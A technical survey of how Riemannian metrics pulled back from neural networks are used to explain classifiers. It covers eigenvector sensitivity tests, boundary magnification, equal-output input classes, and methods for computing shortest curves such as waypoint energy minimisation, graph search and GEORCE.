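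For each of six photographs, observers saw the original and a distorted version for one second each and picked the one that looked more distorted. They did this 120 times per distortion, at varying strengths. The threshold was the strength at which they were right 75 per cent of the time. A network's score was the average logarithm of the ratio between the threshold for the distortion it predicted to be least visible and the threshold for the one it predicted to be most visible. A high score meant that people also found the first distortion much harder to see than the second.

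Ten observers judged distortions from six layers of VGG16, an image classifier. Early layers predicted human sensitivity better than deep ones. The distortions predicted to be most visible became easier to see with depth, but in general so did those predicted to be least visible. Berardino and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers may have learned too many invariances, or that the architecture imposes some. The sixth layer has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so its metric is degenerate. All the distortions in the metric's large kernel tie for least visible, and the algorithm picks one of them.

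A second experiment, with 19 observers, compared models trained on human ratings of distorted images. Their correlations with held-out ratings were nearly equal, at 0.86 for a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters, 0.84 for a weighted version of VGG16, and 0.82 for a model of early visual processing with 12 parameters. But their eigenvectors differed greatly, and the 12-parameter model predicted human thresholds far better than the other two. The four-layer network did somewhat worse than the early layers of an ordinary VGG16. This matters for judging explanations, because two networks can perform almost equally well on a test set and still differ greatly in what they are sensitive to.

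This test compares only the two extremes. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that it cannot distinguish models whose extreme eigenvectors are similar but whose others differ. The test also measures resemblance to human vision. If a classifier is highly sensitive to a pattern that people cannot see, the eigenvector that shows the pattern is still a correct and important explanation. To check whether an eigenvector describes the classifier correctly, one can take a small step along it and compare the change in the output with the predicted length.

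### Turning eigenvectors into scores

Users usually want a heatmap, which reduces the eigenvectors to one number per pixel, patch or word. Bond and colleagues show that this loses the eigenvectors' content when sensitivity is spread evenly over the patches. They measured how unevenly the 20 leading directions are spread over the patches of a vision transformer's internal feature map, using the standard deviation of the patch norms divided by their mean. This ratio was about 4.06 for the summary vector of DINOv2, where a few patches accounted for most of the sensitivity, and 0.026 for the depth estimator Depth Anything V2, where every patch accounted for nearly the same share.

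They then trained a small network to predict each patch's share from the features. Its rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.998 for DINOv2 but only at about 0.20 for the depth estimator. One of their theorems explains the low correlation. If a sensitive direction has nearly equal weight in every patch, a score that treats patches separately can hardly distinguish it from a random direction. Twenty directions still captured nearly all of the depth estimator's sensitivity, but it lay in patterns across the whole image, so a heatmap would have been almost uniform. This ratio is worth computing before drawing a heatmap.

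A transformer converts each token (a word or word fragment) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The 2024 preprint of *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* scores each token by the largest eigenvalue of the metric on its embedding. On HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators marked the words that made a sentence hateful or offensive, these scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.707 with the annotations. An existing method called Relevancy reached 0.700, and Attention Rollout, which combines the transformer's attention weights, reached 0.583.

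The preprint's conclusion that its method is more effective seems justified against Attention Rollout, but not against Relevancy. The standard deviations are about 0.3, so even if all 1,924 test sentences entered the average, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.01 for independent samples, larger than the gap of 0.007. A paired comparison might detect a smaller difference, but the preprint doesn't report one. The annotations are also a doubtful standard for judging explanations of the model, because a classifier may rely on words that no annotator would mark.

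"Eigenvalue" has a different meaning in Costanza and Simpson (2025), in *Riemannian Integrated Gradients*. Their eigenvalues belong to a matrix built along a whole geodesic from the input to a baseline, not to the metric at the input. In flat space, the matrix is

A = ∫₀¹ ∇F(γ(t)) γ′(t)ᵀ dt, with symmetric part Q = ½(A + Aᵀ)

if the path runs from the baseline to the input. The attribution of a unit direction u is uᵀQu, and the diagonal entries of Q are the usual scores of the pixels. If one uses the eigenvectors of Q as directions in place of single pixels, the attributions are its eigenvalues. They still add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. For F(x, y) = xy and the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), all four entries of Q are ½. The pixels get ½ each, whereas the eigenvalues are 1 for the direction (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1), which gives all the credit to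 increasing both inputs together.

Costanza and Simpson propose this as a natural choice of directions and report no experiments. The flat case suggests a problem, since an image with 150,528 coordinates would get at most two nonzero scores, generally one positive and one negative. On a straight line γ′ is a constant d, so Q = ½(gdᵀ + dgᵀ), where g is the average gradient. This matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(g·d ± |g||d|). If g is nearly perpendicular to d, as often happens in high dimensions, the two are large and almost cancel. A curved path can give more nonzero eigenvalues, but it is not yet known whether their eigenvectors would mean anything to a person.

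### Magnification near decision boundaries

For a classifier with two classes, the rank-1 version of the Fisher metric is the full one, because there are no other classes to merge. If p is the probability of the first class and s the difference between the two logits, it is

G = p(1 − p) ∇s∇sᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If the gradient of s is the same at both inputs, a step at the boundary has about 25 times the squared length of the same step at p = 0.99, and so about 5 times the length. Along a curve on which p never decreases, the length from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 is 1.37, and the length from the boundary approaches 1.57 as p approaches 1.

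We can learn little about training from this stretching, because the factor comes from the softmax and would appear in any two-class classifier. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues similarly remark, about earlier work on the output metric, that magnification near the boundary is in some sense necessary for points to be classified correctly. They therefore looked at hidden layers, where the formula does not build in magnification near the boundary.

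They measured the volume element, √det G, which is the factor by which the network magnifies a small region of input space. For the toy matrix with rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), the determinant is 4, so areas double. If the metric is degenerate, its determinant is zero, and the volume element is instead the square root of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. Because the volume element combines the directions into a single number, it cannot show which of them stretch.

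Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights, the volume element depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so before training it has no connection with the task. They then trained small networks to separate points in the plane on either side of a wavy curve. With 250 hidden units, a clear ridge of high magnification formed close to the curve, while with 5 units the shape was only roughly visible. In a network with three hidden layers, the contrast between magnified and unmagnified regions grew from layer to layer.

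For images, they could compute the volume element only along lines and in planes. A network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST to above 95 per cent accuracy, magnified the middle of the line from a 7 to a 6, roughly where the predicted digit changed. ResNet-34, a deep image classifier, did the same on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. There they replaced the ReLU units with a smooth variant called GELU and reached 92 per cent test accuracy. The ReLU version gave similar results, although the smooth theory does not cover it.

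The middle of a straight line between two photographs is also where the image looks least natural, so unnatural inputs might cause the increase in the volume element. One of their controls is evidence against this, because the volume element did not increase in planes through three correctly classified images of the same class, where the blends are just as artificial. It did increase at boundaries the network had misplaced. They also found larger volume elements, on average, at ambiguous digits generated by a VAE than at clean MNIST test digits.

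The team also trained a ResNet with Barlow Twins, a method that learns features from images without labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to those features. Magnification was again greatest near the classifier's boundaries, so the effect does not depend on learning the features from labels. SimCLR, another method that needs no labels, produced no clear pattern. The team suspect that SimCLR's normalisation of the features makes Euclidean distance between them inappropriate, but they did not test this.

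A large peak in the volume element on a logarithmic plot may reflect a modest change in every direction or a drastic change in a few. The last hidden layer of ResNet-34 has 512 units, so the volume element is a product over up to 512 directions, and stretching all 512 by one per cent multiplies the volume by about 163. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave open whether magnification improves accuracy on new data, and note that a network could overfit its geometry and become too sensitive to small changes.

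### Different inputs with the same output

Benfenati and Marta study the opposite extreme, curves of length zero. They put two inputs in the same equivalence class if such a curve connects them. The output never changes along such a curve, so equivalent inputs have equal outputs. Two inputs can also have equal outputs without being equivalent. For example, f(x) = x² has the same value at 1 and −1, but every curve between them passes through points where f has other values, so they belong to different equivalence classes. Under the smoothness and rank conditions of the theory, each equivalence class is a connected smooth surface. For an MNIST classifier with 784 input pixels and ten predicted probabilities, that surface has at least 775 dimensions.

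To explore such a surface, one can follow the kernel. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, which Benfenati and Marta wrote with three colleagues, calls its procedure SiMEC, for Singular Metric Equivalence Class. It works as follows:

1. Compute the pullback metric G at the current input.
2. Find its eigenvectors and keep those with eigenvalue zero.
3. Pick one of them at random, and call it v.
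4. Move from x to x + δv, where δ is η times the square root of the smallest nonzero eigenvalue divided by the largest, and η is a chosen multiplier.
5. Repeat, 1,000 times in the experiments, and force the result back into the range of values that real inputs can have.

A companion procedure, SiMExp, differs only in the second and third steps. To leave the class, it keeps the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues and picks one of them.

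In the second step, rounding errors turn zero eigenvalues into tiny numbers, sometimes negative ones, so the user has to decide how small counts as zero. This cutoff also determines the "smallest nonzero eigenvalue" and therefore the step size δ. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, all eigenvalues shrink by the same factor, so their ratio and δ are unchanged, but the same δ now represents a change 255 times smaller. The preprint instead set the step size to 1 divided by the square root of the largest eigenvalue, which adapts to the scale.

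Even an exact kernel direction is only tangent to the surface, so a step of finite size leaves it. For example, the equivalence classes of the score f(x, y) = x² + y² are circles, and at (1, 0) the kernel direction is (0, 1). A step of 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1), where the score is 1.01 instead of 1. Each further step along the kernel direction adds another 0.01, so after 100 steps the score has doubled. Steps of 0.01 cover the same total distance with a tenth of the drift, ending at a score of 1.10, but take 1,000 iterations instead of 100.

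A remedy that takes less computation is to correct the output after each step by moving the input back along the gradient. In the example, one such correction reduces the error from 0.01 to about 0.00002. SiMEC as published does not make this correction, and its final adjustment of the input to the permitted range can also move the input off the surface.

### What the transformer experiments found

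The experiments used vision transformers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and BERT, a language model, on two text datasets: Measuring Hate Speech, with three classes, and WinoBias, where the model fills in a missing word. The walks took place in the space of embeddings. For images all patches could change, and for text only the token with the highest attribution. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* reports these averages, in which a ranking change means that two classes swapped places in the order of predicted probabilities:

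| Data | Probability of the original class, SiMEC | The same, SiMExp | Ranking changes per 1,000 steps, SiMEC with η = 10 | The same, SiMExp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.983 | 0.844 | 0.07 | 11.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.878 | 0.705 | 0.12 | 18.70 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.884 | 0.439 | 0 | 3.64 |
| WinoBias | 0.610 | 0.503 | 0 | 3.25 |

SiMEC kept the prediction almost constant and SiMExp changed it, as the theory implies. With the smaller multiplier η = 1, SiMEC caused even fewer swaps (0.03 on MNIST and none elsewhere), as expected if drift causes the swaps.

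The comparison with other methods is less convincing. The baseline moved along the gradient, with a little perpendicular noise, so its steps were designed to change the output. Random steps of the same size would have been a harder test. The CIFAR-10 transformer has only ten outputs but at least 3,072 input coordinates, because its embedding is invertible. On average, a random direction therefore has at most 0.33 per cent of its squared length outside the kernel. A random walk might keep the prediction nearly as constant as SiMEC does, without computing any eigenvectors.

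The preprint does report a test closer to this on MNIST. Its comparison method took semi-random steps and checked the label after each one. In the 339 seconds that SiMEC needed for 1,000 images, the comparison method could produce up to 36,000, but many were a single shade of grey or pure noise. After images with very little variation in brightness were removed, an average of 19 remained, whereas all 1,000 from SiMEC passed. This is evidence that SiMEC does not collapse into blank images. But noise also varies in brightness, so an image can pass the filter without looking like a digit.

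SiMEC's images may have stayed close to the original. From one iteration to the next, the decoded images and texts changed by an average of 0.0022 under SiMEC and 0.083 under SiMExp, about 37 times as much. SiMEC's random choice of direction probably helps keep its images close, because if successive directions are unrelated, 1,000 steps end only about √1,000 ≈ 32 step lengths from the start. SiMExp moved in a straighter line and covered roughly ten times the volume.

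Decoding embeddings into something readable adds another error. The vision transformers had an invertible embedding, but for BERT a second model translated embeddings into words. The typical difference between the prediction for an embedding and the prediction for its decoded version was zero for SiMEC and 0.049 for SiMExp. When the two predictions disagreed under SiMExp, they later agreed again in about 11 per cent of cases, after an average of 291 iterations. A decoded sentence may therefore lack the property its embedding was generated to have, and anyone who shows it as an explanation should run the model on the sentence itself.

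The method is practical only for small models because it finds all the eigenvectors of an n by n matrix, which takes on the order of n³ operations. The published version took 0.126 seconds per patch per iteration on CIFAR-10 and about 0.3 seconds per token per iteration on text, so 1,000 iterations on one token take about five minutes. Because the metric has low rank, one can avoid the full decomposition by drawing a random vector and subtracting its component in the few sensitive directions.

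### Surfaces across the kernel

The equivalence classes are surfaces tangent to the kernel, and the output is constant on each of them. Tron, Couëllan and Puechmorel work with these surfaces in *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations*. (A foliation is a division of a space into surfaces of equal dimension, called leaves, like the pages of a closed book.) In *Model-centric data manifold*, Grementieri and Fioresi (2022) instead study a second family of surfaces, orthogonal to the kernel, along which the predicted probabilities change as fast as possible. They call the one near the training images the data leaf. As *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* notes, both groups use a variation of the Fisher matrix and classifiers with ReLU and softmax.

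The first family of surfaces exists wherever the Jacobian has constant rank, because each surface is a set of inputs that give the same output. The second family has no such definition and may not exist. The metric determines a small plane of sensitive directions at each input, but the planes at neighbouring inputs need not fit together into a surface.

For a classifier with inputs x, y and z and logits (x, y + xz, 0), the directions orthogonal to the kernel are the combinations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, x). A path that follows only these directions can start at the origin and move one unit along x to (1, 0, 0). The second direction there is (0, 1, 1), which leads to (1, 1, 1). Moving back one unit along x leads to (0, 1, 1), where the second direction is (0, 1, 0), and following it backwards leads to (0, 0, 1). The path never moves in a kernel direction, yet it ends one unit from the origin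 along the origin's kernel direction, (0, 0, 1), with the same logits as at the start. Smaller loops have the same effect, so no surface through the origin can be orthogonal to the kernel everywhere.

By the Frobenius theorem, the planes fit together exactly when small loops of this kind do not lead out of them. With two classes, each input has only one sensitive direction, and curves that follow it always exist. With three or more classes, the condition can fail, as in the example, and it is generally not guaranteed for a network with smooth activations.

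ReLU networks satisfy the condition because the gradients of the logits are constant inside each linear region. The sensitive directions of the Fisher metric are combinations of the differences between these gradients, and the softmax changes only the weights. The planes they span are therefore parallel throughout the region, and the surfaces are flat. The hypotheses for the data leaf are a ReLU classifier with a softmax output, inputs at which the network is differentiable, and a metric of constant rank. The leaf's dimension is at most the number of classes minus one, or 9 for MNIST.

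The flat pieces need not join at the border between two regions. For example, with the logits (x + ReLU(x + y + z), y, 0), the surfaces are planes of constant z where x + y + z is negative, and planes of constant x − 2z where it is positive. The plane z = 0 meets the border along a line on which x takes every value, so each point of that line lies on a different plane from the other side. The existence result is therefore local, and anyone extending a long path "on the leaf" has to choose how to continue it at every border it crosses.

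In their MNIST experiments, Grementieri and Fioresi found that paths on the data leaf connected valid images of digits, while other leaves contained noisy images. Their conclusion that the training set lies on one leaf can hold only approximately. On a flat piece, the predicted probabilities determine the point, because the piece has no more dimensions than there are independent ways for the prediction to change. Two slightly different fives in the same linear region with identical predictions must therefore lie on different leaves. The leaf contains the changes that affect the prediction, and its nine dimensions leave little room for slant, stroke width and the other ways in which handwriting varies.

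The same structure can be used for attacks. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note that Tron and colleagues used the geometry of the pulled-back Fisher metric to design adversarial examples. Moving an image out of its equivalence class as fast as possible changes its label, but doesn't necessarily make it a convincing member of the new class.

### What equal outputs explain

A pair of inputs with the same output is direct evidence that the output does not depend on the differences between them, at least in that combination. How informative this is depends on the pair. An ImageNet classifier's kernel has so many dimensions that an arbitrary member of a photograph's equivalence class is likely to be the photograph plus a pattern nobody can describe. That input may also be far from anything in the training data, in which case the matching output is weak evidence of how the network treats real photographs.

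The method is more useful when the user restricts what may change. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* provides algorithms that can update selected patches or tokens and leave the rest unchanged. The user can then test whether the background of a photograph can change substantially while the prediction stays the same. If it can, the prediction does not require the original background. In a CIFAR-10 example from the paper, SiMExp altered a picture of a cat until the model classified it as a dog at iteration 750, though it still looked like a cat. Part of the change was in background pixels, which suggests that this model's prediction depends on them.

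A direction can also be in the kernel even though the prediction depends on the feature it changes. Suppose a detector's score is min(1, x + y), where x and y measure two pieces of evidence, each sufficient alone. At (1, 1) the score stays at 1 after any small change, so every direction is in the kernel and the metric is zero. Removing either piece of evidence completely also leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The eigenvectors at (1, 1) don't reveal this dependence, but the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does, because the score rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the line.

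## Computing a shortest curve between two inputs

A curve can show a dependence that the eigenvectors at its endpoints miss, but infinitely many curves connect any two inputs. A metric is meant to identify the shortest one. Metrics derived from a classifier often cannot do this, however good the solver, because they assign zero length to too many steps.

### Many curves can be equally short

Suppose the metric comes from a single score f, so that G = ∇f∇fᵀ, and let γ be a curve from a to b. By the chain rule, ∇f(γ(t))·γ′(t) is the rate at which the score changes along the curve. The length is therefore

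L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |d f(γ(t))/dt| dt ≥ |∫₀¹ (d f(γ(t))/dt) dt| = |f(b) − f(a)|

Equality holds exactly when the rate never changes sign, meaning the score never reverses direction between f(a) and f(b). Every curve with this property is a shortest curve. If the score rises steadily along a curve, it also rises along a slightly bent version of that curve, so the shortest curve is usually not unique when the input has two or more coordinates.

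The distance can be greater than the bound. For f(x) = x², the bound between −1 and 1 is zero, but the distance is 2 because the score has to fall from 1 to 0 and rise again. Adding a second coordinate can make the bound attainable, as with x² + y², where a curve can follow a circle of constant score. Images have so many coordinates that the bound is probably attainable for most pairs, though this is not guaranteed. It is worth plotting the score along the straight line before running a solver, because if the score rises all the way, that line is already a shortest curve.

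For f(x, y) = x, the straight line from a = (0, 0) to b = (1, 0) has length 1 under the metric. A detour through (0.5, 1) is 2.24 times as long in ordinary length, but its length under the metric is also 1, because x increases all the way. Damping with ε = 0.01 turns G into a diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 0.01. The straight line then has length √1.01 ≈ 1.005, and the detour has length 2√(1.01 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 1.025. The straight line is now about 2 per cent shorter, but only because of the damping term, which does not depend on the network. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* calls this term a structural part of the metric rather than a numerical convenience, which seems right, since without it there would be no single shortest curve to compute.

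Salek and Enguehard expect damped geodesics to approach those of the undamped metric as ε shrinks, and straight lines as it grows. But when there are many undamped geodesics, it matters which of them the damped ones approach. If the score rises along the whole curve, we can use the score s itself as the clock. For small ε, the damped length is then approximately

|f(b) − f(a)| + (ε/2) ∫ |dγ/ds|² ds

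and the shortest curve is the one with the smallest integral. The integrand is small where the gradient is large, because the score then rises by the required amount over a short Euclidean distance. Weak damping therefore favours steep regions. Salek and Enguehard infer the opposite, that a geodesic avoids regions of high gradient as much as possible. This does not follow for a single score, because the total change in the score is the same on every shortest curve, and steps at right angles to the gradient are free however steep the region. On a plateau, where the gradient is zero, the approximation fails. The damped length there is √ε times the Euclidean length, so a curve crosses the plateau in a straight line.

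The Fisher metric gives a similar bound for the whole list of class probabilities. The square roots of the probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares add up to 1. If a probability p_c changes by a small amount dp_c, its root changes by dp_c / (2√p_c). The squared Fisher length, Σ dp_c² / p_c, is therefore four times the squared distance that the point moves on the sphere. As the input moves from a to b, the point moves from the roots of the prediction p to those of the prediction q, and no route on the sphere is shorter than the great-circle arc between them. Every curve from a to b therefore has a Fisher length of at least

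2 arccos(Σ √(p_c q_c))

For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.1, 0.9), the sum is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the bound is about 1.85.

With two classes, any curve along which the first probability never reverses direction attains this bound. With more classes, the predictions must also follow the arc. The arc from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), for example, has its midpoint at (0.44, 0.44, 0.12), so the third probability rises slightly and then returns to 0.1. This restricts the curve more than a single score does, but the metric's large kernel still leaves nearly all input directions free at every point.

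### Minimising energy over waypoints

The most common solver replaces the curve with a chain of waypoints x₀ = a, x₁, …, x_T = b and moves all but the two ends. Let h be the map from which the metric comes, such as the logits or a hidden layer. The velocity between two neighbouring waypoints is T(x_{i+1} − x_i), and the resulting rate of change in the output is approximately T(h(x_{i+1}) − h(x_i)). Putting this into the energy gives

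E = (T/2) Σ |h(x_{i+1}) − h(x_i)|²

The Jacobian no longer appears in the formula, so computing the energy takes one forward pass per waypoint. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) uses this formula for generators. In Zaher and colleagues' counterfactual method, h is a generator followed by several layers of a robust network. They fix both ends of the curve at first, and later release and re-anchor the far one. For the Fisher metric, h is the list of values 2√p_c. Damping adds ε|x_{i+1} − x_i|² to each term of the sum.

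To lower the energy, an optimiser also needs its gradient, which for waypoint i is

T J(x_i)ᵀ (2h(x_i) − h(x_{i−1}) − h(x_{i+1}))

This takes one backward pass per waypoint and doesn't require forming the matrix J. A step against the gradient moves the output at x_i toward the midpoint of its neighbours' outputs, as far as changing the input allows.

Minimising energy also makes the output change by equal amounts between successive waypoints, because a curve of given length has the least energy at constant speed. Two steps of 1.4 have energy 3.92, whereas steps of 0.8 and 2.0 have energy 4.64. Both pairs add up to 2.8, so minimising length does not stop the waypoints from bunching together. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) minimises energy rather than length because the optimisation behaves better.

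In pseudocode, with damping, the method is:

```
given: inputs a and b, map h, damping eps, number of steps T

x[i] = a + (i/T) * (b - a)              for i = 0 ... T
repeat:
    H[i] = h(x[i])                      for i = 0 ... T      (forward passes)
    E = (T/2) * sum over i of
          |H[i+1] - H[i]|^2 + eps * |x[i+1] - x[i]|^2
    g[i] = gradient of E at x[i]        for i = 1 ... T-1    (backward passes)
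    x[i] = x[i] - rate * g[i]           for i = 1 ... T-1
until E has stopped falling
return x and the length
    L = sum over i of sqrt(|H[i+1] - H[i]|^2 + eps * |x[i+1] - x[i]|^2)
```

With T = 50 and 500 rounds, the 49 free waypoints need 24,500 forward and backward passes, about 80 times as many as Integrated Gradients with 300 steps. For 224 by 224 colour images, the optimiser adjusts 7.4 million numbers, compared with 25,088 in a latent space of 512 dimensions. Both are feasible, but convergence is slow. Each waypoint is directly coupled only to its two neighbours, so corrections spread gradually along the chain. Even with a constant metric, plain gradient descent needs about four times as many rounds when T doubles. Starting with T at about 10 and inserting midpoints later therefore saves time.

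Weak damping slows convergence further. If ε is one per cent of the top eigenvalue, the pull on a waypoint is 101 times weaker in a kernel direction than along the top eigenvector. The damping, which is supposed to select a unique curve, therefore takes effect last. An optimiser that stops when the energy has nearly levelled off may return a curve that still depends mostly on the initial curve.

Too few waypoints can produce a worse error. In the earlier strip example, steps inside the strip count ten times their ordinary length, so the straight line has a total length of 2.8, while the detour around the strip has a length of 1.48. With ten steps, a solver that evaluates the metric only at the start of each step can place one waypoint on each edge of the strip and jump across at the ordinary length of 0.2. Nine steps then cover the remaining 0.8, and the computed energy is 5 × (0.2² + 0.8²/9)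 ≈ 0.56, about half the detour's 1.10. The solver would report a length of 1.0 for a route whose true length is 2.8. With 100 steps, the same jump gives a computed energy of 2.32, which is higher than the detour's. The forward-pass formula also misses any output change that reverses between two waypoints.

### Splines and faster optimisers

A spline describes the whole curve by a few control points, which leaves fewer numbers to adjust and rules out jagged curves. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a cubic spline with 8 coefficients and minimises its energy on a grid of 10 points with 20 rounds of gradient descent. This takes very little compute, but 20 rounds may not be enough to move far from the initial curve. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) instead represents the curve by a small neural network that takes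 the time t and returns a latent point. In both methods, a curve with few adjustable numbers may be unable to follow a sharp bend.

For a generator with random output, such as a VAE decoder, *Geodesic Clustering in Deep Generative Models* (2018) minimises the expected energy over the noise. This adds to the energy of the average images a penalty for latent regions where the decoder is uncertain, which draws the curve toward regions with plenty of data. However, if the noise at neighbouring waypoints is independent, doubling the number of waypoints T roughly quadruples the penalty while hardly changing the energy of the average images.

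*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* works with a language model's hidden activations and divides each curve into 50 steps. It uses L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients, and holds the Jacobian fixed when computing each gradient. This saves time, but the gradient omits how the metric changes as a waypoint moves. In the strip example, where the metric is a multiple of the identity, an optimiser that starts from a straight line could slide waypoints along the line but never move them off it, even if the line ran slightly off centre and a small sideways move would help. A metric that treats directions differently can still bend the curve, though not necessarily into a geodesic.

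GEORCE keeps the missing term. As Rygaard and Hauberg (2025), in *GEORCE*, describe it, each round fixes both the metric and its derivative at the current waypoints. This leaves a quadratic problem with an exact solution, and the waypoints move toward that solution by a step that the algorithm halves until the energy falls. They prove that the energy converges to a local minimum, and in their tests the algorithm was much faster than standard optimisers and found shorter curves. The price is that it inverts a d by d matrix at every waypoint, where d is the number of coordinates. The operation counts below are for T = 50 and leave out constant factors:

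| Optimiser | Operations per round | With d = 512 | With d = 150,528 | Convergence near a minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | Td² | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹² | Linear |
| Quasi-Newton | T²d² | 6.6 × 10⁸ | 5.7 × 10¹³ | Faster than linear |
| Newton, exploiting sparsity | Td³ | 6.7 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | Quadratic, but needs second derivatives |
| GEORCE | Td³ | 6.7 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | Close to quadratic when T is large |

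With linear convergence, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round, while quadratic convergence roughly doubles the number of correct digits each round. Because GEORCE requires matrix inversions, it is a good choice in a latent space but impractical for pixels, unless the metric has low rank and the Woodbury identity can replace those inversions. It also needs a non-degenerate metric, so using it with a classifier's metric requires damping. *Curveball Steering* (2026) adds a small damping term even to metrics from decoders, after averaging them over several trained decoders.

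Ranking distances may not require a solver. The squared length of the straight line is an upper limit on the squared distance, and twice the line's energy is a looser limit. Yu and colleagues compared straight-line energy with computed geodesic distances between 100 images in the latent space of a simple autoencoder. With only 8 points per line, the rank correlation was above 0.99 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is good evidence for using straight-line energy to rank distances in such spaces. It provides little information about the shortest curve's route, or about a classifier's metric, where a straight line may cross a boundary that a detour avoids.

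### Searching a graph

Waypoint methods improve a curve by small steps, so they can stop at the strip's straight line, which is itself a geodesic. A graph search compares very different routes. It works as follows:

1. Sample points in the region between and around the two inputs.
2. Connect each point to its k nearest neighbours in Euclidean distance.
3. Give each connection its length under the metric.
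4. Find the shortest chain of connections from a to b with a standard algorithm such as Dijkstra's.

Salek and Enguehard used 10,000 points and k = 15 for a classifier with two inputs, and the graph was always connected. It has at least 75,000 connections. At ten gradients per connection, it needs at least 750,000 gradients, which takes little compute for a tiny network but a lot for an image classifier. More importantly, the number of points required grows exponentially with dimension. A grid with ten points per axis has 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. For images, Salek and Enguehard's Geodesic IG uses a variational heuristic instead of the graph. For generators, *Atlas Generative Models and Geodesic Interpolation* (2021) describes building the graph in the latent space, which is practical if that space is small.

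Salek and Enguehard weight each connection by its Euclidean length multiplied by the summed norms of the gradient along it. This gives the length under the metric |∇f|² I, which counts steps in every direction, whereas the rank-1 metric in their theory, ∇f∇fᵀ, counts only changes in the score. For f(x, y) = x, their formula gives the detour through (0.5, 1) a length of 2.24 instead of 1. Their graph method therefore avoids regions of high gradient, but not under the metric in their theory. To use the rank-1 metric, one would weight a short connection by the absolute difference between the scores at its ends.

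They also mention A*, a faster search that uses an estimate of the remaining distance, and propose Euclidean distance as the estimate. A* is only certain to find the shortest chain if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining length. Euclidean distance can exceed it on a plateau, where the true length is close to zero. The lower bound |f(b) − f(x)| is a safe replacement. Plateaus can also undermine their remedy for a disconnected graph, which adds a link between the closest points of the separate parts. They expect such links to be long, so that the search uses them only as a last resort, but a link across a plateau has a length close to zero however far apart its ends are in Euclidean distance.

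A graph path also has corners, and adding more points doesn't always remove the error in its length. If each point on a square grid connects only to its four direct neighbours, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has length 2 however fine the grid is, while the straight line has length 1.41. In low dimensions, it therefore makes sense to use the graph to choose between the main routes and then refine the best one by minimising energy.

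### Solving the geodesic equation

A geodesic under a smooth, non-degenerate metric satisfies a differential equation for each coordinate k:

γₖ″ + Σᵢⱼ Γᵏᵢⱼ γᵢ′ γⱼ′ = 0

The numbers Γᵏᵢⱼ are the Christoffel symbols, which describe how the metric changes from place to place:

Γᵏᵢⱼ = ½ Σ_l (G⁻¹)ₖₗ (∂ᵢGⱼₗ + ∂ⱼGᵢₗ − ∂ₗGᵢⱼ)

The Christoffel symbols are all zero where the metric is constant, and geodesics there are straight lines. Computing the symbols requires the inverse of G, which does not exist if the metric is degenerate, and the derivatives of G, which involve second derivatives of the network. In d dimensions there are d³ symbols at every point, which is 134 million for 512 latent coordinates and 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for the pixels of an image.

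For a single damped score, with G = ∇f∇fᵀ + εI, the equation simplifies so much that nobody has to compute the symbols:

γ″ = −(γ′ᵀHγ′) / (ε + |∇f|²) ∇f

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Each step needs only one gradient and one product with H. Salek and Enguehard suggest that solving the equation directly could be orders of magnitude faster than their variational method, and this formula supports their suggestion, but only for the amount of computation per step.

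For a logit of a plain ReLU network, however, H is zero inside every linear region, so a solver that relies on automatic differentiation computes γ″ = 0 everywhere and always returns a straight line. The true geodesics bend where they cross between regions, as light does when it enters glass, and derivatives taken inside a region don't capture this bending. Energy minimisation works better because it compares outputs on both sides of a border.

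The equation also requires a starting point and a velocity, whereas an explanation usually has two endpoints. A shooting method guesses the velocity, integrates the equation, measures how far from b the curve ends, and corrects the guess. Rygaard and Hauberg report that convergence can depend on the first guess and that the approach scales poorly. They compared such solvers with GEORCE on spheres of increasing dimension and ended any run that exceeded 24 hours or 10 gigabytes of memory. Direct integration is more useful for following a sensitive direction away from one input, where the velocity is known but b is not.

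### Training a network to find geodesics

All these solvers start again for every pair of inputs. A learned, or amortised, solver does the computation in advance by training a network on many pairs. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* describes one that takes two endpoints and returns the curve in a single forward pass. In preliminary runs its curves strayed far from the straight line, so the paper used L-BFGS for all its results. The paper attributes the problem to a training objective that did too little to keep curves near the data. The low rank of the metric may have contributed, since a curve can move far within the metric's kernel while adding almost nothing to its length.

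A network can also learn distances instead of curves. *Short and Straight* (2023) trains a network to represent the distance from a point by making it satisfy the eikonal equation, under which distance grows by one unit per unit of length along a geodesic from that point. Following the steepest descent of the learned distance, with steepness measured by the metric, then traces a geodesic back to the point.

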